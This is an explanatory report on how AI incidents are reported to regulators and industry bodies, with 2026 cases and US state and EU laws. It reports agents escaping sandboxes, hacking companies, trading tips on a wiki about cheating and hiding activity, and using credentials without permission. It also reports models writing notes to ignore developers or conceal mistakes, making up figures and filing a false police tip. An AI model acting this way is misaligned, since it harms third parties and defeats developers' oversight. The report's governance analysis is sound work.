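# Voluntary and Mandatory Reporting of AI Activity to Shared Monitoring Bodies

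## What is reported, to whom, and when is it compulsory?

AI activity reporting means telling someone outside a company what its AI systems have done. Developers, the companies that train AI models, hold much of this information, as do deployers, the people and organisations that put the models to use. Much of it concerns agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with little human direction, often through software tools. Agents send messages, run code and fill in forms, so their mistakes can affect people who never chose to use them.

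Some reports go to a shared monitoring body, which can be a regulator, a government technical agency or an industry forum. It receives reports from several developers or deployers so that it can compare them. For example, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revised its cyberattack reporting form in November 2026, it expected better data to help it connect events that would otherwise look separate, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

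Reporting is mandatory when the law requires it and penalizes failure to report, and voluntary when a party may decline without legal penalty. In the United States, reporting was still mostly voluntary at the end of November 2026. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report after an agent breaks out of its test environment, that no federal law clearly requires a report, and that state laws define reportable events narrowly.

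### What there is to report

Suppose a developer is testing an agent on a practice copy of a county's building-permit website, and the copy fails to load. Without being told to, the agent searches the web, finds the county's real site and applies there for a permit to build a garage at an address that does not exist. A clerk spends part of a morning on the application before rejecting it. This case is invented, but *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a similar real one, in which an Anthropic model under test filed visa applications on a live US government site after its practice form failed to load.

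The developer could report the agent's activity log whether or not anything went wrong. The log would hold every search, page load and submission, including those from the many runs in which the practice site loaded and the agent behaved properly. Someone who sees only the bad run cannot work out how often agents do this. In October 2026 CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary practices for organisations that train and test agents. One is to keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs from which investigators could reconstruct an agent's actions, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). Keeping a log does not mean sending it to anyone. Logs can contain users' data, and attackers can sometimes recover sensitive details even after a company has disguised them, according to *Open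 Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits set for it. The garage application qualifies on the second count, whether or not it harmed the clerk. Official definitions are narrower, and they disagree. The three US agencies use the term "control incident" for significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident has the AI system as its source. Hoefer notes that the event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The garage application therefore probably counts, if one bogus form is "significant". It would not count if an outsider had planted the instruction to apply in a web page, since the agencies treat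 an agent that follows an attacker's orders as instructed. Sidhu and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, define incidents mainly by harm that has already happened, such as death, injury or damage to property. Under those definitions, the garage application is probably not an incident.

A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. If the agent had filled in the county's form and the site had rejected it because the phone number was missing, the developer would have had a near miss to report. Some writers, including Wei and Heim (2025) in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents. The US agencies define the two separately, which is more convenient because legal duties often depend on harm. Most of the evidence probably lies in near misses. Wei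 and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Nobody knows whether the proportions are the same for AI. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI.

Reports can also cover general safety knowledge, which need not involve an event. An example would be a finding that agents whose practice site fails tend to look for the real one, or that a new model can find and exploit flaws in government websites. Another developer can act on such a finding before anything happens. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) gives the example of a company that revises its own safety policies after learning of a new capability elsewhere. Wei and Heim would put the test environment's open internet connection in a related category, the "issue", which is a condition that makes an incident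 possible and so could have been reported before the agent used the connection.

### Sharing information and reporting incidents

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes between "information sharing" and "incident reporting", terms that people often use interchangeably. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It defines information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers, governments and civil society, in which participants both give and receive. This exchange depends on trust and dwindles if people fear that what they share will lead to penalties. The Forum defines incident reporting as formally notifying a government body that an event meeting set criteria has occurred. This notification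 is one-way and usually required by law, though the Forum acknowledges that a company may also notify an authority voluntarily.

The developer is sharing information if its safety staff tell their counterparts at other companies that agents search for live websites, but it is reporting an incident if its lawyers send a state office a dated account of the garage application.

The distinction is useful, but it combines two separate questions: whether information flows continuously or only after an event, and whether the law requires it. Companies volunteer incident reports, and a legislature could require a continuing flow of records. The Forum also concludes that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better, because a mandatory rule broad enough to catch them could bury the serious reports and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. That policy conclusion does not follow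 from the definitions alone. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, instead proposes including near misses in the mandatory rules. The Forum's members would bear the burden of such a duty, which is a reason to discount its view a little, but this does not weaken its argument about volume.

### Who receives the report

The county is the obvious first recipient of a report, because it holds the bogus application and can delete it, search for others like it and close whatever gap the agent used. Jay Clayton, head of the White House task force on AI, said in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) that after the visa episode the task force had told Anthropic to help affected organisations patch their systems. The county can also report to the developer, because the clerk may notice the problem first. Sidhu and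 colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But a county with one strange application cannot tell whether other counties have received one as well.

A regulator can demand records, question other developers, order a developer to cut its test agents off from the internet, and impose a fine where the law provides for one. These powers also make companies hesitate to report frankly. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may be reluctant to solicit reports that would reflect badly on its own performance.

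A technical agency without enforcement powers can advise developers but cannot give them orders. NIST is the main American example. Under its plans from November 2026, it intends to update its guidance on responding to incidents, bring developers together to compare experience, and study how companies should log what agents do, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It might use the garage report to recommend that a test halt when its practice site fails, though no developer would have to comply. People may tell an agency more when it has no enforcement powers. The US aviation regulator handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and Wei and Heim say this helped win the trust of those who report.

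A report to an industry forum can reach the engineers who may be running the same flawed test next week. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 that lets a company use the information it receives only for defined safety and security purposes, such as improving its evaluations or defences. The county and regulators might never hear of the matter. The Forum told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

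Publication makes the report available to everyone else. Hoefer lists some who could use a body of such reports: evaluators looking for behaviour to test, insurers who want to know which controls reduce risk, and courts that must tell a foreseeable failure from a new one. A plaintiff's lawyer could also use a published report, because a candid account of the garage application would state what went wrong, when the engineers found out and which safeguard fell short, which is roughly what someone suing the developer would need to prove. Developers therefore have a reason to give the public a less detailed version than they give the county or the forum.

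### How much choice the developer has

The least binding arrangement is fully voluntary reporting. The developer that finds the garage application in its logs can choose whether to tell anyone, and staying silent breaks no rule or promise.

A developer that publicly pledges to disclose any action its agents take on outside systems has slightly more reason to report, because if it keeps quiet and a journalist finds out, it looks dishonest as well as careless. Reporting is still voluntary, because the developer wrote the promise, decides what it covers and can withdraw it, and no official can penalise it merely for failing to report. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is a similar voluntary pledge, although it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight rather than incident reports, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign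 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. President Trump described its principles as "morally binding". It carries no penalties, and the signatories need not publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. The law can still reach some broken promises indirectly, because the US Federal Trade Commission may pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its systems, as CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains. The offence would then be the deception, however, and a company that had promised nothing would be harder to reach.

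Governments can also keep reporting voluntary but make it more attractive. They usually do this with a safe harbour, a legal promise that a report made in good faith will not be used against the reporter, or will reduce the penalty. GovAI recommends trying this for AI. CISA already offers a milder protection for cyberattack reporting, since it can shield voluntary reports from disclosure. With a safe harbour, the developer's lawyers might advise it to report the garage application promptly, when they would otherwise have advised it to wait.

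Under a trigger-based duty, the developer must report when a condition named in the law is met. The wording of that condition determines which events must be reported. A trigger of death or serious injury excludes the garage application, while a trigger of "any uninstructed action on an outside system" covers it, along with a great many trivial events. Companies read such wording closely. Wei and Heim describe state data breach laws that exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

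Under a continuous duty, no particular event triggers a report. The developer would have to send its activity records to the shared monitoring body all the time, so nobody at the company would decide whether the garage application was worth mentioning. Somebody at the monitoring body would have to spot it among millions of other lines. The body would also hold a great deal of other people's data.

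A legal duty to report may change little if it is poorly enforced. For a developer that thinks only about money, the expected legal cost of staying silent is the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. With a $1 million fine and a one-in-fifty chance of discovery, that is $20,000, which could easily be less than an honest report would cost in legal fees and bad press. If there is no fine or no chance of discovery, the expected legal cost is zero, and a developer has only its conscience and reputation to consider, as it would under a voluntary pledge. The White House task force came close to creating such a duty in October 2026, when it called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* mentions no way of checking whether companies comply and no penalty if they don't. About a week later, Clayton was still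 describing mandatory reporting as something the task force was considering. Even an unenforced duty differs somewhat from a pledge, because a government can put pressure on companies in other ways and many companies obey the law without calculating the expected penalty.

The chance of discovery depends largely on verifiability, which is how well an outsider can check that a report is true and leaves out nothing reportable. The county can confirm from its own files that the garage application arrived, but not that the agent did nothing else that day.

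Opting out means declining to join a reporting system or withholding some of the records it asks for. A developer may do this openly in a voluntary system, but in a mandatory one it risks a penalty if someone notices.

How much a report matters depends on the harm that could follow without it. For a fictitious garage, that harm is a clerk's wasted morning. The potential harm would be far greater if the same agent had gained access to the controls of the county's water supply.

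## How well did voluntary disclosure work in 2026?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each admitted that models being tested had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic also admitted that their agents had misused public websites. Probably none of these incidents legally required a report, so the companies were mostly free to decide what to disclose. They disclosed a good deal, but in the best-known cases someone else usually went public first.

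### Six cases and their dates

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own chronology. From May, other OpenAI agents had been using DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board for trading tips, according to Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters report, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Also in May, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a test that was supposed to have a fictional target, according to ANI's *Google's Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending reached non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare,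 Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026).

The last two cases are Anthropic's. In July, one of its models, practising on randomly chosen web pages, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports a separate incident in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before doing so. Anthropic did not name the site, but the forms were apparently the visa applications that Hoefer described.

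The dates below come from company and government statements or, where there are none, from press reports. The Medicare dates after the event are in Australian time.

| Case | Event | Developer learned of it | Affected party told | Government told | Made public | First to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | From 10 July | 19 July; linked to Hugging Face 20 July | By 21 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July; OpenAI told the EU, date unpublished | 16 July; OpenAI's role 21 July | Hugging Face |
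| DseWiki (OpenAI) | From May | Weeks before 4 September | The site's host said he had heard nothing | No date published | 4 September | Outside researchers, through Reuters |
| Gemini (Google) | May | Late July, from its testing contractor | Yes, date unpublished | Yes, date unpublished | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September (the affected party is a government agency) | 24 September | Australian prime minister |
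| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | City police 7 October; White House 9 October | 9 October | Police and Anthropic, on the same day |
| Government forms (Anthropic) | Unpublished | Late September | Yes, date unpublished | White House 9 October | 9 October | Anthropic |

Press accounts of the delays differ because they count from different dates. Tom's Hardware counted ten days from 11 July, when the agents were already inside, to when OpenAI told Hugging Face whose models were responsible. By OpenAI's chronology, the company took at most two days, because its first alert came on 19 July. A harsher count could start in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board, so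 the May observations did not prompt action in time.

The starting point matters just as much for the police tip. Philadelphia police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident", but the dates they gave in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) put the delay at 81 days. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police. In the Medicare case, OpenAI sent its email 84 days after the breach, and its security team had documented the breach at least 29 days before that email. A legal deadline that ran from discovery could therefore have cut most of a month from the Medicare delay and perhaps a week from the police one, but it would not have shortened the longer periods before anyone at the companies knew.

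OpenAI attributed the delay in the Medicare case to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, as Fischer and Presta noted. The way OpenAI gave notice also annoyed the Australians. It emailed an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public, and staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later. OpenAI could have used a more direct contact, since Australia's deputy prime minister had travelled to California in early September to meet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other technology leaders, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026).

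Australia was responsible for some of the remaining delay. According to documents the government tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out day by day, the agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the country's signals intelligence agency the same day. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. Meanwhile, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. So the two weeks between the email and the prime minister's announcement are poor evidence that OpenAI was secretive, though the month before the email suggests fairly strongly that it was slow.

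### Four companies with the same contractor

Gemini's test environment belonged to Irregular, an Israeli company that also tested models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Models from all four developers reached real companies during such tests, and Irregular says it notified all the relevant labs in late July. This is the closest 2026 came to a controlled comparison of voluntary disclosure, because the labs had similar incidents with the same contractor and learned of them at about the same time.

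Anthropic published a notice on 30 July after reviewing its past test runs (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published its own on 4 August (OpenAI, 2026). Meta had disclosed its case by 10 August, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described it. Google told the three companies and federal authorities but said nothing in public until The Wall Street Journal sent questions in September. According to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), Google was by then one of the few large developers that had not disclosed a security lapse.

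Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google did not regard the episode as misalignment, the usual term for AI systems pursuing objectives that nobody intended. Google said that the hacks had done no harm and that Gemini had stopped each time it recognised that it was inside a real company. Gemini may really have behaved differently from Anthropic's model Claude, which tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, according to a later assessment by Anthropic. But other developers would also like to know how often a model stops when it notices its mistake, and they would have had one fewer example if the Journal had not asked. Google did notify the hacked companies privately, which counts in its favour because they needed the information more than the public did.

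Three developers published within about two weeks of Irregular's notice, and the fourth had decided against publishing. This suggests that a company's own view of what matters had a large effect on whether the public found out, though the comparison covers only four companies and Google's case was arguably the mildest.

### DseWiki

In the DseWiki episode, a developer decided that an incident was the wrong kind of thing to report. In late August, a group of researchers searched the web for traces of unauthorised agents. The group included Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale. They found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) gives the count as roughly 17,000 posts. The researchers rebuilt deleted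 pages from the site's edit history and found that the agents had advised one another on cheating at tasks and hiding what they were doing.

The researchers had to infer where the posts came from. About half the agents had given themselves names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Public server logs pointed to a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI employees had also visited the site repeatedly after the activity, which the researchers took as a strong sign of a link between the agents and the company. The site's moderator had been deleting the agents' pages since June, while the agents made backup copies to get around the deletions. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki, said after the story broke that OpenAI had not been in touch.

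Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the German activity weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the consequences of the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that some inside the company, including legal advisers, resisted investigators who wanted to look more widely. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged an investigation, and said the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in that report. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement about the lawyers.

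OpenAI gave its explanation on 5 September, the day after the story appeared. It had handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident because a third party had suffered a breach, while the wiki activity had seemed more like a research finding, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. In a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI added that neither it nor the wider AI community had "a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, including examples that do not resemble ordinary security incidents.

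This explanation is partly plausible. Anyone may edit a wiki, so a flood of posts on one doesn't look much like a break-in, and a security team works from procedures written for break-ins. One outside specialist, Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London, thought that some of the agents' tampering with the site did amount to attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed. The claim about standards is weaker. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets reporting deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of certain serious incidents, though it is unclear whether thousands of posts on a neglected wiki would count. The ambiguity and the bad timing probably both contributed, since an episode that fitted no category was easy to put aside in a month when the company already had one scandal to manage.

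The evidence for all of this was on a public website, so nobody needed an inside source or a legal power to uncover it. Once people knew what to look for, they found more. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that independent researchers had identified several more sites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had taken unauthorised actions. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers still finding new sites.

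### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI published its promised framework on 16 September. The fullest press account is by Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee may flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment teams then review. The case goes onto one of three tracks:

- "Ready for disclosure", with a target of publication within six business days.
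- "Minor investigation", with a target of twelve business days.
- "Larger investigation", with no fixed deadline. OpenAI expects to use this track mostly for complex cases that involve third parties.

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, though it may have to hold back details because of security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations. An employee who wants a case published and is overruled can take it to senior leadership. The people who decide therefore all work for OpenAI, and the company remains free to keep a case to itself, as Forlini (2026) observed in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. OpenAI said the framework favours transparency when the significance of an incident is uncertain, which is roughly the opposite of how the company had treated DseWiki.

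Six cases came with the framework. An unreleased model wrote notes to itself that included directions to ignore messages from its developers, and OpenAI found 27 of these. Another model, during training, left notes telling its later self to conceal mistakes. A third, while looking for earnings figures in a California county, used exposed credentials without permission, failed to find the figures and made them up. Models uploaded files to public hosting services without asking the user, in one instance to get a web link to cite for an answer the model had worked out itself. Agents in supposedly separate training runs exchanged messages through an internal software store. Agents told to use only local files shared a workbook through public websites.

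Most of these six cases would never have become public if OpenAI had not disclosed them, because the evidence was in its own training logs. Several were close to near misses, and legal definitions based on harm would not have covered them. A developer that only wanted to look good would probably not have published a model's note that it felt "no obligation to be subservient". Publication was slow, though. The earliest case dated from October 2025, eleven months before anyone outside OpenAI heard of it.

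The Medicare breach was not among the six, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia about it less than a week earlier. On 18 September, someone in the Australian minister's office read about the framework and wrote to the agency's security chief to ask which category the breach belonged to and whether OpenAI would publish it. Presumably it belonged on the track without a deadline, since it was complicated and involved a third party, and the Hugging Face case would have gone there too.

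The framework's firm targets therefore apply mainly to cases that concern OpenAI alone, and there are none for the incidents that outsiders have most reason to care about. Delaying publication can be reasonable, because other attackers may use a flaw in somebody else's website if a company publishes it before the owner has fixed it, and Services Australia itself wanted a say over timing. But neither reason justifies delaying a private warning to the owner. The six-day and twelve-day targets are for publication, and a two-day target for a phone call would have helped Services Australia more than either.

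### How much credit the companies deserve

The case for voluntary reporting is stronger than the year's headlines suggest. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach includes a detailed chronology and extracts from the agents' reasoning, and the company let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate and publish separately. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing what it described as billions of agent evaluation and training runs. Services Australia learned of that intrusion from OpenAI's email, and Philadelphia police learned of the false tip from Anthropic. In both cases, the company could probably have hidden the incident by saying nothing.

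One published report also led other companies to find incidents they had missed for months, at no cost to any regulator. OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and Irregular alerted Google after the Hugging Face news broke. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was disclosing voluntarily because no industry-wide framework existed, and that he hoped its reports would inform shared standards and regulations.

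It is harder to say how voluntary these disclosures were. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the breach on 16 July, and had already gone to law enforcement. OpenAI's own alert came three days later. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, while The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that staff did not realise the models had broken out again until Hugging Face's disclosure. Both accounts may be accurate if the alert was internal and Hugging Face's announcement allowed OpenAI to connect the activity to the breach. Either way, silence would have been dangerous for OpenAI, because law enforcement had been informed and Hugging Face was searching for the culprit. Similarly, OpenAI promised the disclosure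 framework a day after Reuters revealed the wiki episode, and Google commented when a newspaper contacted it.

Anthropic's October report is better evidence of willingness to disclose, because no outsider seems to have been close to exposing what it reported. Even so, the police issued a statement the same day that described the company's report as still to come. US officials also announced that day that AI companies must notify affected parties, and a Federal Trade Commission spokesman said the process was "not optional", according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). Anything a company has published since then is therefore harder to count as voluntary.

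The companies also controlled what their disclosures contained. On 28 July OpenAI added seven short updates to its first statement. A day later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted them with Hugging Face's much fuller account. OpenAI's long report came four weeks later. Google named neither the hacked companies nor the version of Gemini. Anthropic left out the names of the organisations its models had affected, at the request of some of them, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. That is a fair reason, but without the names, outsiders who want to check the claim of "minimal real-world impact" don't know whom to ask.

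Voluntary reporting did better at explaining how AI systems misbehave than at warning the people affected. Once OpenAI and Anthropic decided to publish, they often gave more technical detail than a mandatory form would have required. Their private warnings were inconsistent. They took at most two days to reach Hugging Face, nine to reach the Philadelphia police and at least 29 to reach Services Australia, and the man who hosted DseWiki apparently never got one. A short, early message would have been useful to them even if it was incomplete, but nothing obliged the companies to send one.

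Fortune (2026) reported that after the DseWiki story, Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether this proved the need for mandatory requirements. It is reasonable to infer that a mandate would have brought earlier disclosure, but less certain that it would have covered DseWiki, since a duty with a narrow trigger might not have applied.

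### The incidents nobody found

The cases here are only those that somebody detected and made public, which seriously limits what we can conclude about the year. People discovered the DseWiki activity because the agents wrote in plain text on a public site that kept its edit history. Hugging Face had a security team that could catch an intruder. The false tip went into the police website's spam and would probably have stayed there. An agent that quietly changed a record at a small business with no security staff would leave much less evidence, and nobody knows how many such events there were.

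Comparing two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many incidents went undisclosed. Suppose developers had disclosed 40 incidents, and outsiders had independently found ten, eight of which were already on the developers' list. It would then be reasonable to guess that developers were disclosing about four-fifths of all incidents. The 2026 searches do not allow a proper estimate, because volunteers looked mainly where agents leave public messages, and thousands of posts on one site may count as one incident or many. The overlap they found is still discouraging, since OpenAI had not disclosed DseWiki and researchers soon found more sites that the public had not known about.

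Not all the missing cases show a lack of candour by the companies. Developers must have failed to detect some incidents themselves. The table would also omit any case in which a developer told a website's owner about a flaw and helped fix it, but published nothing.

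## What does the law require developers to report?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring the developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents, and the EU's AI Act contains a similar duty. These rules probably did not cover most of the incidents of 2026, because New York's and Illinois's laws take effect only on 1 January 2027 and all four apply mainly to incidents involving death, injury or heavy damage. The US government has published a much broader definition of what developers should report, but only in voluntary guidance.

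### The state laws

The California Legislature acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in 2025. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* then rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act along the same lines, and the Illinois General Assembly followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws now serve as a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models across the country.

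All three apply to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Deployers have no duty to report. If an agent a hospital bought injured a patient, the hospital could report it to the state through the channel developers use, which is also open to the public. But the developer, which would have to report the injury, might never hear of it.

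Every frontier developer must report, but the states can fine only "large" ones, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded start-up that trained a frontier model before it had any customers could therefore break the reporting rule without risking a fine under it, so its duty to report would be little stronger than a voluntary pledge.

The three laws share a definition of the "critical safety incident" that a developer must report. It covers:

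- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds), or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

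A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. So a developer would have to report a model that escaped and injured one person, but probably not one that escaped and destroyed $900 million of property without hurting anyone, unless the model had also deceived the developer.

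The states differ more in their deadlines and recipients. The table sets them beside the EU's rule for general-purpose models.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU (Article 55 and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours from learning enough for a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
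| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Contents | Date, why the event qualifies, a short plain statement, whether it involved internal use | Same | Same | Seven items at first, then a root cause analysis and related patterns |
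| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to report it within 24 hours to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, such as the police.

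The wording of the deadlines could matter as much as their length. Under California's law, a company that is still confirming the facts could argue that it has not yet "discovered" an incident. In New York and Illinois, the deadline starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. That would make it harder for developers to wait for an internal investigation to finish, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case.

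None of the three reporting sections requires a developer to notify the people affected by its model. These laws would not have fixed the main weakness of voluntary disclosure in 2026, which was that private warnings came late. Other laws fill part of the gap. All 50 states require companies to notify individuals of breaches that expose certain personal data, and public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of finding it material to investors, as CNA explains. But the duty to notify people of a breach falls mainly on the organisation that suffered it, rather than the company whose agent broke in.

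The public will also learn little from the state reports, because all three states exempt them from public-records requests. Officials will instead publish anonymised, aggregated summaries each year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer choose the other schedule, while New York and Illinois must agree to it. These summaries would give officials the developer's conclusions but not the activity records behind them. In California and Illinois, the clauses that let officials forward incident reports to the federal government do not mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*,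 find such limits confusing, because the federal government is better placed than a state agency to act on a threat to national security.

Illinois also requires an annual independent audit from 2028. The auditor must check whether the developer complies with the law's section on safety frameworks and transparency, which covers the developer's process for identifying and responding to incidents. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so an auditor could arguably approve a developer without checking whether it had reported every incident it should have.

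### The Hugging Face breach under state law

The Hugging Face breach is a useful test of the state definition because it was the most serious known case of the year and OpenAI published a lot about it. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks for a hacking test and confined its agents to an environment without internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw.

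Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Arnold and Llerena rule these out for the breach because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. The breach therefore doesn't qualify even as a loss of control, which would otherwise describe it well.

That leaves deception, which has several elements. A developer must report only if all of them are present.

*The model used deceptive techniques against its developer.* The agents tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers. This looks like cheating, but Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents may simply have used every available means of solving the task. They wrote in July, before OpenAI published its long account, that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

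*It did so to subvert controls or monitoring.* The agents certainly got around a control, since OpenAI had cut them off from the internet and they found a way onto it. Whether they did this by deception is less clear, because it's possible to get around a control without deceiving anyone.

*It happened outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.* The breach began during a test of hacking ability, so OpenAI could argue that it had tried to elicit hacking. Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met anyway, because OpenAI designed the test to be solved in a controlled environment and did not plan for an attack on a real company. Their reading seems better, because if the clause exempted any hacking that began during a hacking test, it would exclude the cases where a report would be most useful.

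*It demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.* Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy. Greater hacking ability makes a disaster more likely, but so do most improvements in AI, and the breach fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. One could reasonably argue that the element was met, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control, and the agents did both. A model that can breach a technology company might also be able to breach a power grid. Still, a company's lawyers could decide in good faith that the event did not demonstrate a material increase in risk.

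A developer must report only if every element is met, so the duty is narrower than any single element suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that deception, the testing exception and catastrophic risk each had a 60% chance of being decided against the developer, and that these chances were independent. The chance that it had to report would be only about 22%. A developer could therefore think each element more likely than not to be decided against it and still conclude that it probably had no duty to report. Fischer and Presta judged at the end of November that no breakout had clearly met the definition.

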